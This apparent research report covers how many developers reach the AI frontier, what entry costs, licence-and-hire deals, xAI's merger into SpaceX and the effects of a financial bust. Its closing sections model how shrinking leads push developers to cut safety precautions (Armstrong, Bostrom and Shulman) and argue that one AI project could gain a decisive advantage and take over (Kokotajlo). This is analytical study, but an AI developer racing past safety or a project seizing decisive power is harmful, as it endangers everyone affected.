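### Which costs bar entry and which bar parity

The cost of a training run alone does not keep a well-funded company out. Training Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling took about $25 million of compute at typical rental prices. If final runs made up 12 to 23 per cent of the lab's research compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, all of that compute would have cost roughly $110 million to $210 million. That is too much for most universities and volunteer groups, but not for a startup with famous founders or a large company from another industry. Such a company also needs people who know how to train large models, but it can save money by starting from open weights.

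Matching the leading developers costs far more because the spending recurs every year. If OpenAI splits its planned $50 billion for 2026 evenly between research and inference, as it did in 2025, research alone will take $25 billion, more than a hundred times the estimate for Inkling. A developer that wants to own its data centres needs even more money up front. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information, while Epoch AI puts the figure at $38 billion.

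Thinking Machines Lab's first $2 billion was enough to enter the field, but it would cover only about two weeks of OpenAI's planned spending on compute. Vipra and Korinek's prediction is therefore more accurate about matching the leading companies than about entering the field, although several companies, not just one or two, could still afford to try to match them in 2026.

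## How many developers reached the frontier, and what drew them

By the middle of 2025, twelve developers had trained a model with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute that went into GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. Under the chip assumptions used earlier, a training run of this size costs about $22.5 million.

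### Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the line. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two more a month during 2024, and the total had passed 30 by June 2025. Epoch AI's latest list has 33 models, 19 of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table lists each developer under the year of its first model on the list.

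| Year | New developers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI, Inflection, Google | 3 |
| 2024 | Z.ai, Mistral, Anthropic, Saudi Aramco, Nvidia, Meta, xAI, ByteDance | 11 |
| 2025 (to June) | Huawei | 12 |

Thinking Machines Lab became at least the thirteenth developer to reach the frontier in July 2026, when its Inkling model narrowly passed the threshold. Amazon's Ergo would qualify too if Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens or more.

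Because the rule measures compute rather than ability, it leaves out DeepSeek, whose V3 model outperformed Llama 3.1 with a third of the compute the rule requires. The list probably also misses some lesser-known developers. Epoch AI searched exhaustively for models from seven companies that clearly had enough chips, but looked only briefly at many others. It named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

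### Estimating undisclosed compute

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, Epoch AI estimates the training compute by multiplying the two figures together and then by six. It based its estimate for GPT-4 on the number of chips and the length of the training run, and its estimate for Mistral Large on the reported cost and a cloud company's prices.

Epoch AI estimated the undisclosed training compute of models such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then read off the compute that matched the model's score on each curve and took the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it hid the compute of known models one at a time and estimated it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5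 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it on the list.

Test scores can't be used to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because extra computation when the models answer also raises their scores. Epoch AI included OpenAI's o1 and o3 because OpenAI had plenty of chips and had probably built both on a model at least as good as GPT-4o.

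Three developers only narrowly make the list. Inflection reported exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimates for Huawei and Aramco are 1.1 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 1.5 × 10²⁵ would shorten the list from twelve developers to nine.

### Why a fixed threshold overstates the frontier

When GPT-4 came out, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold was about half the compute of the largest known training run. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which took the lead with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 46 times the threshold.

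The same thing had already happened at GPT-3's scale. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found two notable models above 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2020 and 54 by the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number at 324 or more, including less notable models. Very few of those were near the frontier by then.

An alternative is to count models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. By that rule, Kumar and Manning found 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no clear trend. They expected the number to stay at about 15 a year until 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. They also expected the total number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP to rise from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028.

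The number of developers within a factor of ten of the largest training run fell from eleven at the end of 2024 to five by mid-2025. The largest run on Epoch AI's list at the end of 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴. Grok 3 raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵, and by mid-2025 only xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had a model estimated to meet it. Meta's was the largest Llama 4, whose release it had postponed. Epoch AI also tracks these five developers as leading users of chips, so estimates of training compute and data on chip use both suggest a group of about five.

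This relative count is also flawed, because one unusually large run more than halved it even though the other developers had become no less capable. Kumar and Manning's figures show that the largest run's share of training compute varies widely from year to year. In 2020, GPT-3 took 46 per cent of the compute used to train all notable models, which left room for at most one other run of its size. The largest share was 15 per cent in 2022, 37 per cent in 2023 and about 10 per cent in 2024.

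### Entrants before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, and the thirty months after ChatGPT end in May 2025. Nobody released a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier period, so using that threshold would attribute every entrant to ChatGPT. A fairer comparison counts how many developers in each period got close to OpenAI's best published model. Cottier's survey of GPT-3's followers makes this possible because it used a threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

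| | GPT-3 to ChatGPT | The 30 months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model to match | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10²³ | 10²⁵ |
| Threshold as a share of that model's compute | 32% | 48% |
| Other developers that passed it | 10 | 11 |

The number of developers that followed the scaling results hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because Cottier stopped counting three months before ChatGPT's release, left out mixture-of-experts models, and counted some partnerships as one developer. But it doesn't support the idea that few developers followed until ChatGPT appeared.

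Following became more expensive. The earlier models each took roughly $1 million to $10 million of compute, while reaching 10²⁵ FLOP took about $20 million for the final run alone. The higher price by itself should have reduced the number of followers, but something made developers willing to pay more.

Most of the eleven later followers were also at work before ChatGPT. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and Z.ai had already trained large language models, and Anthropic and Inflection already existed. Only Mistral, xAI, ByteDance and Aramco appear to have started in earnest afterwards. Among developers that got this far, ChatGPT seems to have raised budgets more than it attracted new entrants.

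Counts of smaller models show less clearly whether ChatGPT drew developers in. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counts 21 models above 10²³ FLOP published in 2022 and 42 in 2023, which looks like a response to ChatGPT. But the number was already growing fast. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) gives running totals of 5 models by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, a sixfold rise followed by a fourfold one. The last total probably should have included another 94 models, so the apparent slowdown may not be real. Training a model of this size was also getting cheaper every year, which could have raised the count even without ChatGPT.

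The clearest surge after ChatGPT was among developers with less ambitious models, such as those in China's "hundred-model war".

### Four explanations for entry

Four causes could have drawn these developers in, and each leads us to expect different entrants at different times.

| Cause | Who should enter | When |
|---|---|---|
| Published scaling curves | Research groups that already have chips, and people leaving them | From 2020 |
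| Visible demand and revenue | Companies with products to sell, and startups | From the end of 2022, and faster as revenue grows |
| Fear of a rival or a foreign state | Companies with a business to protect, and governments | After each success by a competitor |
| Cheap capital | Startups without income | When interest rates are low |

Scaling curves are a good explanation for what drew the earlier followers. Most were research laboratories, and several had no obvious way to make money from a large language model. The explanation also fits the two startups founded before ChatGPT, Anthropic and Inflection. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on the scaling papers, and Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman said in March 2022 that computers were close to generating language about as well as people do.

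ByteDance is the best evidence that published scaling curves were not enough to draw developers in. It had money, engineers and access to the same papers, but for three years its leaders paid no attention to the path those papers showed. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, complained to staff in January 2024 that they had begun discussing GPT only in 2023, whereas the best model startups were founded between 2018 and 2021.

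Founders at the time often expressed fear of rivals. Elon Musk said in an April 2023 interview that he was starting late but wanted to offer a third option besides Google and the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral told investors that year that an American oligopoly was forming and that Europe had no serious contender. Google's "code red" also fits this explanation. Fear of a foreign state explains the national programmes better than most of the twelve developers. Huawei is the strongest case among the twelve, since it trained its model on its own chips while American rules kept it from buying Nvidia's best.

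Founders have reasons to tailor their stated motives to their audience, as when a European startup seeking European money mentions American dominance. Some motives also fit none of the four causes. Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that DeepSeek's main reason for researching general AI was curiosity.

Cheap capital is a poor general explanation for why so many developers entered frontier AI. American interest rates were near zero until March 2022 and above 5 per cent by the summer of 2023, and venture investment worldwide fell by more than a third that year. Yet Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding. Investors had less money overall but were eager to put it into AI because they believed in the technology, and that belief needs its own explanation. Cheap money may still have helped Anthropic raise its first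 funds in 2021.

### Revenue came after most of the entrants

OpenAI's revenue in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month, was reportedly $28 million. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together so that customers switching between them do not distort the trend. The table shows the paper's figures beside the number of developers above 10²⁵ FLOP.

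| Date | Combined revenue, annual rate ($ billion) | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | at least 12 |
| August 2026 | 105 | at least 13 |

The revenue figures are imperfect. When a customer buys access through a cloud company, OpenAI records only its share of the payment, but Anthropic records all of it. Anthropic's revenue, about $65 billion of the $105 billion, is therefore higher than it would be by OpenAI's method. The error is far too small to affect the trend. Revenue rose threefold in 2024, more than fourfold in 2025, and another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

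Eleven developers had already reached the frontier when the two companies' revenue was 6 per cent of its August 2026 level. Actual revenue therefore cannot have drawn most of them in, but expected revenue could have, since investors and executives had ChatGPT's early growth to extrapolate from.

If revenue already earned were the main attraction, the largest wave of entrants should have come in 2025 and 2026. Some developers did enter then, including Thinking Machines Lab and Microsoft's in-house team, but Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether more entered in those years than in 2024. The revenue clearly paid for the leaders' next models.

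### What timing can and cannot separate

The first scaling papers on large language models appeared nearly three years before ChatGPT, so timing helps to isolate their effect. Ten developers followed in the first thirty months, which is good evidence that the published results, together with GPT-3, could attract developers without a mass market. This evidence cannot show which of the two mattered more, because the scaling laws and GPT-3 came out only four months apart.

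Timing does little to show whether demand or rivalry drew developers in, because Google learned within the same few weeks that the public wanted a chatbot and that a competitor had one. Startups offer a partial test. They had no existing business to defend, so their entry suggests opportunity more than rivalry. But Musk's stated wish to counter Google and OpenAI shows that a startup can have both motives.

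Other changes arrived at about the same time. DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper in March 2022, Nvidia's H100 became available that September, and Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023. Anyone who began a project in mid-2023 had better guidance on training, faster chips and a free model to study, as well as ChatGPT's example. Large models also take months or years to plan and train, so a release date is a poor guide to when a company decided to build one. OpenAI, for example, had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023.

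### Self-driving cars

Many companies can enter a field without anything like a scaling law to guide them. California issued its first permits for testing self-driving cars to three companies in September 2014, and about sixty held one by the end of 2018. They had no formula for how many test miles or how much computing power would produce a car that needed no driver. The field also had little visible revenue, because the best-known project, Google's, had almost none.

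The companies entered the field because they expected an enormous market and feared missing it. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in 2016 that driverless cars were existential for his company, since a competitor that had them could undercut it. Money was also cheap. General Motors bought the startup Cruise in 2016, and Ford committed $1 billion to another, Argo AI, the following year.

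Scaling curves were therefore probably not necessary to attract dozens of companies to AI. A vivid demonstration, a large potential market and fear of a rival might have been enough.

Driverless cars and frontier AI differ more in what happened after companies entered. Ford had promised driverless cars for ride-hailing by 2021, but Ford-backed Argo closed in 2022 without delivering them. xAI led a popular ranking of language models less than two years after it was founded. Part of the difference is that a chatbot can be useful despite its mistakes, whereas a car that makes mistakes can kill someone. But xAI also knew that more chips and data would bring it closer to the leaders, and roughly how much of each it needed. The scaling curves may better explain how so many AI developers got near the frontier than why so many tried.

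## Departures, absorptions and mergers since 2024

Some developers that got near the frontier did not stay there. In November 2023 Inflection became the second developer to announce a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and four months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. Within another five months, Amazon had hired staff from Adept, and Google had hired staff from Character.AI. In 2026 xAI became a division of SpaceX. Most developers that lost their place at the frontier, however, were overtaken by rivals and are still building models.

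### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all left through a kind of deal called a "reverse acquihire" (Ha, 2025, *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*). A large company offers jobs to the startup's founders and the researchers it most wants, and pays the startup for a licence to its models and code. The startup can pass much of that fee on to its investors, who might otherwise object to losing the team. The startup then appoints a new chief executive and continues under the same name with the remaining staff, who are usually too few to train another frontier model.

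The licence is normally non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using its technology and license it to others. A non-exclusive licence can also avoid the American requirement to report large acquisitions and wait before completing them, because the law generally counts a patent licence as an acquisition only if it is exclusive. Hiring people doesn't have to be reported either. According to Fortune (2024), critics suspected that Microsoft had structured its Inflection deal this way so that regulators could not block it, which Microsoft denied.

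| Startup | Founded | Money raised | Large company and date | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2022 | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million |
| Adept | 2022 | over $410 million | Amazon, June 2024 | about $330 million |
| Character.AI | 2021 | at least $150 million | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion |

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Mustafa Suleyman founded Inflection with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member. In May 2023 the company released Pi, a chatbot meant to be friendly and emotionally intelligent. In early March 2024 Inflection announced a new model that it said came close to GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of their colleagues.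 The rest of the company turned to selling AI to businesses.

David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI and Google, started Adept with several other researchers to build agents, programs that operate other software on a user's behalf. According to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, Adept found that it could not keep building its own large models without raising more money, and it considered selling itself to companies including Meta. Amazon instead hired Luan, four other founders and most of the staff. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reports that about 20 people stayed at Adept. They continued to work on agents using its existing models.

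Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google and left when Google would not release it. In August 2024, Google hired them back with about 30 of the company's 130 employees. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal, which also included a licence. That is about $90 million per person hired if the licence is given no value. Character.AI said that many more pretrained models had become available, so it would rely more on other developers' models and focus on its product.

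The people who left these startups kept building models. Suleyman's team became the core of Microsoft's in-house effort, which by 2026 was training its own large models, and Shazeer became a technical leader of Google's Gemini. The Inflection deal removed one independent developer but helped create another project with far more money. Amazon got less from its deal, as Luan ran its AGI Lab, which Amazon had closed by July 2026.

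### What the competition authorities decided

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave the fullest public account of how merger law applies to such a deal. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Inflection first considers whether Microsoft had acquired a business. British law defines an "enterprise" by its activities, not its legal form, and the CMA concluded that a team with the relevant know-how could qualify as one, even without other assets. AI models quickly become obsolete, so the people who develop them are the core of the business. Microsoft had also licensed Inflection's technology, and the team could continue its earlier plans inside Microsoft.

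The CMA then needed evidence that the two companies overlapped. It treated ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's activities because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 per cent of the British market, measured by visits to chatbot websites. That share brought the deal within the CMA's powers, although Inflection contributed at most five percentage points of it.

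The CMA decided that it had the power to block the deal, but cleared it on 4 September 2024. Pi was about as capable and accurate as many of its competitors, but Inflection had not managed to increase or keep its users. Competitors could easily copy Pi's emotional style if customers came to value it. None of the potential business customers that had tried Inflection's model found it more attractive than the alternatives. Losing Inflection would therefore make little difference to competition.

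Britain's CMA treated hiring a whole team as a merger, but it took a different view of investments that kept developers independent. Its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) and *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) both found that the partnership did not qualify for investigation as a merger, even though the investment in OpenAI ran to billions of dollars.

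Other competition authorities also looked at these deals, but none had stopped the staff from changing employers. Germany's competition office also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped the case after member states withdrew their requests for a review. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into the Inflection deal and asked Amazon about Adept, and the Justice Department later examined Google's agreement with Character.AI.

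### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

xAI raised $20 billion from investors in January 2026, but even this was modest beside its plans for data centres. On 2 February Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, bought xAI in a deal that valued the two together at $1.25 trillion, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. SpaceX paid entirely in shares. xAI's owners received 0.1433 SpaceX shares, worth about $75, for each of their own, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*.

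In *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, Asplund puts xAI's part of the total at $250 billion. He estimates that xAI and the social network X, which xAI had bought in 2025, had a combined revenue of $3.8 billion a year, so the price was about 66 times revenue. xAI gained a parent with a profitable satellite business and better access to money. *xAI Blasts Off* predicted that the merger would make xAI's research easier to finance because SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, which it did in June.

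The laboratory took the name SpaceXAI and released new models quickly, including Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026) reports that Musk called Grok 4.6 "objectively #1" in AI. But *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that he renamed an internal chat group "Sell compute because we can't compete" that same month.

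SpaceX was by then renting much of its computing power to competitors. According to the same report, Anthropic pays it about $3.1 billion a month and Google about $800 million, which together come to about $11.7 billion a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's whole AI division earned $7.6 billion, 52 per cent of the company's revenue, so the payments must have risen sharply since the summer.

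Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". GPUs are the chips that train and run models. By that measure, a chip rented to Anthropic is worth more than one used to train a weaker model. Ehsan points out that SpaceX is renting chips to the companies it is trying to catch up with, which use them to build and sell better models.

SpaceX has not given up on Grok. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, reports that the company disbanded the team behind its image generator and moved engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities. It also plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Texas and Arizona. The AI unit, renamed SpaceXSI by November, still has the aim, money and computing power of a serious project. Since either side can end the rental agreements at short notice,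 SpaceX could take its chips back for a large training run within months, though it would lose substantial rental income.

### Why developers gave up or fell back

The cost of the next model is the clearest cause in Adept's case. The company said that its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to AWSInsider (2024). A year later, Luan said that he did not want to run a company that sold only small models, and that he thought each of the four research problems remaining before AGI would need a "two-digit billion-dollar" cluster of chips, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*. Even the smallest such cluster, at $10 billion, would have cost 24 times what Adept had raised. Luan was defending his own decision to leave, but his estimate is consistent with what the leading laboratories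 have since spent.

A good model was not enough to sustain Inflection without customers. The company had raised more than three times as much money as Adept, and the CMA found its chatbot broadly comparable to many others. But it lacked users, so it had no obvious way to pay for a better model. Microsoft paid a $650 million fee, less than half of what investors had put in.

Character.AI had millions of users, but they came to talk to its characters and had little need for the most capable model. Once the company could get adequate models from others, it no longer had to pay to train its own. Aleph Alpha and China's 01.AI also turned away from frontier models, in their case to business software. SpaceX found a better business in renting chips to model developers, but it has not fully withdrawn from developing frontier models itself.

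Losing staff is harder to separate from the other causes. In the licence-and-hire deals, the founders had already decided to withdraw, usually because of money, and the departures completed the withdrawal. Other developers survived serious staff losses. Thinking Machines and xAI both released new models after founders had left, although the departures may help explain why xAI fell behind despite its chips.

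Experienced people who leave can also start new competitors. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* reports that two of Gemini's original technical co-leads left Google in 2026 to found a company. Amazon wound down most of its Nova models, but this also freed resources for another attempt at a strong model. Counting only departures would therefore exaggerate how much the field has narrowed.

### Two, three or four leading laboratories

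The best-known description of the top of the field in late 2026 is from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual AI survey, *The State of AI Report 2026*, which calls the frontier "a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google" (Benaich, 2026). When he wrote this on 8 October, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Google led Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers.

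The new version of the Intelligence Index published later that month fits this description only loosely. Google's best model scored eight points below Anthropic's but only four above Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Maximum distance from the top score | Developers included |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 10 points | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| 15 points | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot |

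Moonshot is therefore the strongest challenge to the three-lab description. But it did poorly on very long tasks in Amazon's December comparison, and because customers increasingly use AI for such tasks, that is a good reason to leave it out for now.

The evidence for adding Meta or SpaceXAI is weaker. Meta's open model was well behind the leaders in Amazon's comparison, which did not include Meta's closed models. Grok did well at building web applications in July, but TMTPost judged it clearly behind the leading models on harder programming tests. Musk's admission in November also suggests that Grok was behind. He had an interest in pushing his engineers to work harder, but a much stronger one in telling the public that Grok was ahead.

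Sales are more concentrated than test scores. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* describes an analysis by The Information of 34 leading AI startups. Their combined revenue was close to $80 billion a year, 112 per cent more than six months before. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 89 per cent of it, about $71 billion. The other 32 companies shared roughly $9 billion, an average of about $275 million each, and only Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition among them had passed $500 million.

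This concentration of revenue, measured by the sum of squared shares, is equivalent to at most 2.5 companies of equal size, compared with 4.5 for the computing power of the five leading developers. The comparison is imperfect because The Information counted only startups. It left out Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, which have large AI revenues, and many of the 34 companies it included sell applications and do not train frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI also pass part of their revenue to the cloud companies that resell their models. The 89 per cent figure is good evidence that no independent startup is close to these two in sales, but it greatly overstates their share of the whole AI market.

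High sales had not made the two companies secure either, and they still depended on investors to pay for part of their lead. The Decoder puts their combined cash losses at more than $30 billion a year, mostly because of training.

### What a financial bust would do to the field

If investors lost confidence, many developers would run short of money at the same time. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the American railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

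Railroad building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. At its peak in the early 1870s, it took nearly 5 per cent of American GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined bankrupt lines after the crash of 1873. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. After 2000, surviving telephone and internet carriers similarly bought the networks of bankrupt competitors.

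Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could play Morgan's part because they earn large profits from other businesses. A startup that has promised to buy years of computing power has no such income to fall back on if its funding stops. The AI Now Institute also argues that the big technology companies have enough money to withstand short-term losses until they eventually gain. Three of the four already own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic, so they would be natural buyers.

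Regulators might not prevent this. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets, and the British cases support them. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal more than five months after the staff had moved, and it took fifteen months from its first request for comments to decide that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was too weak to matter. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a developer that has run out of money, so many purchases in a bust would be easy to approve.

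The opposing case is that a crash would make computing power cheap. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) compares the AI boom to the laying of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and expects that a crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy at bargain prices. The policy proposal *After the AI Crash* (2026) would have the US Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and pay for research that companies stop funding. Either kind of owner could rent chips to newcomers.

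The saving could be very large. At Epoch AI's estimates, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over four years, that is

38 ÷ 4 + 0.9 = $10.4 billion a year

Someone who bought it after a crash for a tenth of the original price would pay

3.8 ÷ 4 + 0.9 ≈ $1.9 billion a year

Kshirsagar doubts that such bargains would be worth much. Railroad tracks and fibre lasted for decades, but he gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years. He thinks only the four big technology companies could afford to keep replacing them, and that two-year-old H100s would be nearly worthless in a crash in 2027. That seems too pessimistic. If chips lose about 28 per cent of their value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, they keep about half of it after two years, and rental prices for AI chips rose in early 2026. A crash would reduce prices much further,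 but mostly because demand had fallen, since the chips would still calculate as fast as before.

Open-weight models would survive a crash. Kshirsagar, who is otherwise close to Wheeler's view, accepts that they could make later innovation possible, as old fibre did for internet companies. Anyone could run a downloaded model on cheap chips and start a business without pretraining anything. However, the company would start with the best model published before the crash, and it would still need money and researchers to train a better one, just after investors had lost heavily on training models.

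The two predictions are compatible because they concern different companies. Cheap fibre helped online shops and streaming services far more than it helped new telephone carriers, and a few large companies ended up owning most of the networks. A bust in AI could likewise increase the number of companies that adapt and sell models while reducing the number that can pay for the next frontier training run.

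## What more rivals do to a leader's advantage

By mid-2026 at least thirteen developers had trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. One of them could still get far ahead of the others for a long time, under some plausible assumptions about how widely capability varies between projects and how much the projects learn from one another.

### The expected gap between first and second

Suppose that each of n projects has a random capability between 0 and 1, independent of the others, with every value equally likely. The n values divide the interval into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the expected gap between the best project and the second-best is

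1 ÷ (n + 1)

The gap shrinks from one third with two projects to one eleventh with ten. The same arithmetic gave the gap between the starting dates of two takeoffs.

This result depends on capability having a ceiling, which here is 1. With more projects, the second-best one ends up closer to that ceiling, which leaves the leader less room to be ahead.

If projects' progress follows an exponential distribution, it has no ceiling, and a project's chance of getting one unit further is the same however far it has already come. The leader is then ahead of the runner-up by the same average amount however far the runner-up has got, so adding rivals doesn't change the expected lead. In a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme values are more common, a project that has got far is likely to get much further. With more projects, the runner-up tends to get further, and the leader's expected lead grows.

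The table compares the three cases. The heavy-tailed one is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a capability x is 1/x². The units differ between columns, so only the change down each column matters.

| Projects | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 2.84 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.99 |

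It is hard to tell which column best matches frontier AI. Scores on most tests cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they bunch together at the top even when the underlying abilities differ. Training compute has no such limit, and the largest run's share of all notable training compute varied from about 10 to 46 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Swings that large suggest a heavier tail than the uniform case allows, but five years of data are not enough to be sure.

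The projects are also far from independent, because their researchers read the same papers and they hire one another's staff. If four-fifths of each project's capability comes from methods they all share and one-fifth from its own random draw, the shared part cancels out and the expected gap falls to 0.2 ÷ (n + 1). Two such projects are on average one fifteenth apart, while the top two of ten independent projects are one eleventh apart. Shared methods can therefore narrow a lead more than extra competitors do.

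Copying is different. However many companies distil the leader's model, how far they trail depends mostly on how long copying takes.

### Racing to the precipice

A small lead may also be dangerous if it makes developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

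A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The "enmity" e is 0 when teams don't care who wins and 1 when they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. The two are equal when

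s = Δ ÷ e

If the leader were any more careful, the second team would win by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore chooses this level of safety, or complete safety if Δ is greater than e, and wins. A smaller lead leaves it less room for precautions. The average lead is µ ÷ (n + 1), so the leader tends to take fewer precautions as the number of teams grows.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, or nobody's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

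| What each team knows | µ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 4 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 4 | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. In every case, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, but AI has many public leaderboards that reveal this information.

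The result on the number of teams depends on capability being uniformly distributed. If capability were instead exponentially distributed and known to everyone, the leader's expected advantage would be the same for any number of teams, and extra teams would add no danger. The model also assumes that the first AI is so powerful that finishing first is what matters. It describes how recklessly the winner acts, and some team wins however many compete, so it is not evidence that rivals prevent a decisive lead.

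### Kokotajlo's case for a modest lead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden takeoff. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's expectation that takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would be able to take over.

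He used military history as his measure, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier, as the Germany of 1939 might have defeated the world of 1910. If progress is 10 times as fast, a thirty-year lead shrinks to three years, and if it is 100 times as fast, to less than four months.

Kokotajlo then had to explain how a project could get that far ahead. Hanson and Christiano had argued that it would need to innovate faster than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project either publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and every project can use what the others publish. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead, even if the others together discover far more.

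He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, since they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. He also did not think a secretive project would run out of money quickly. DeepMind had never made a profit at the time, and its parent company covered the losses.

### Trade, coalitions and theft

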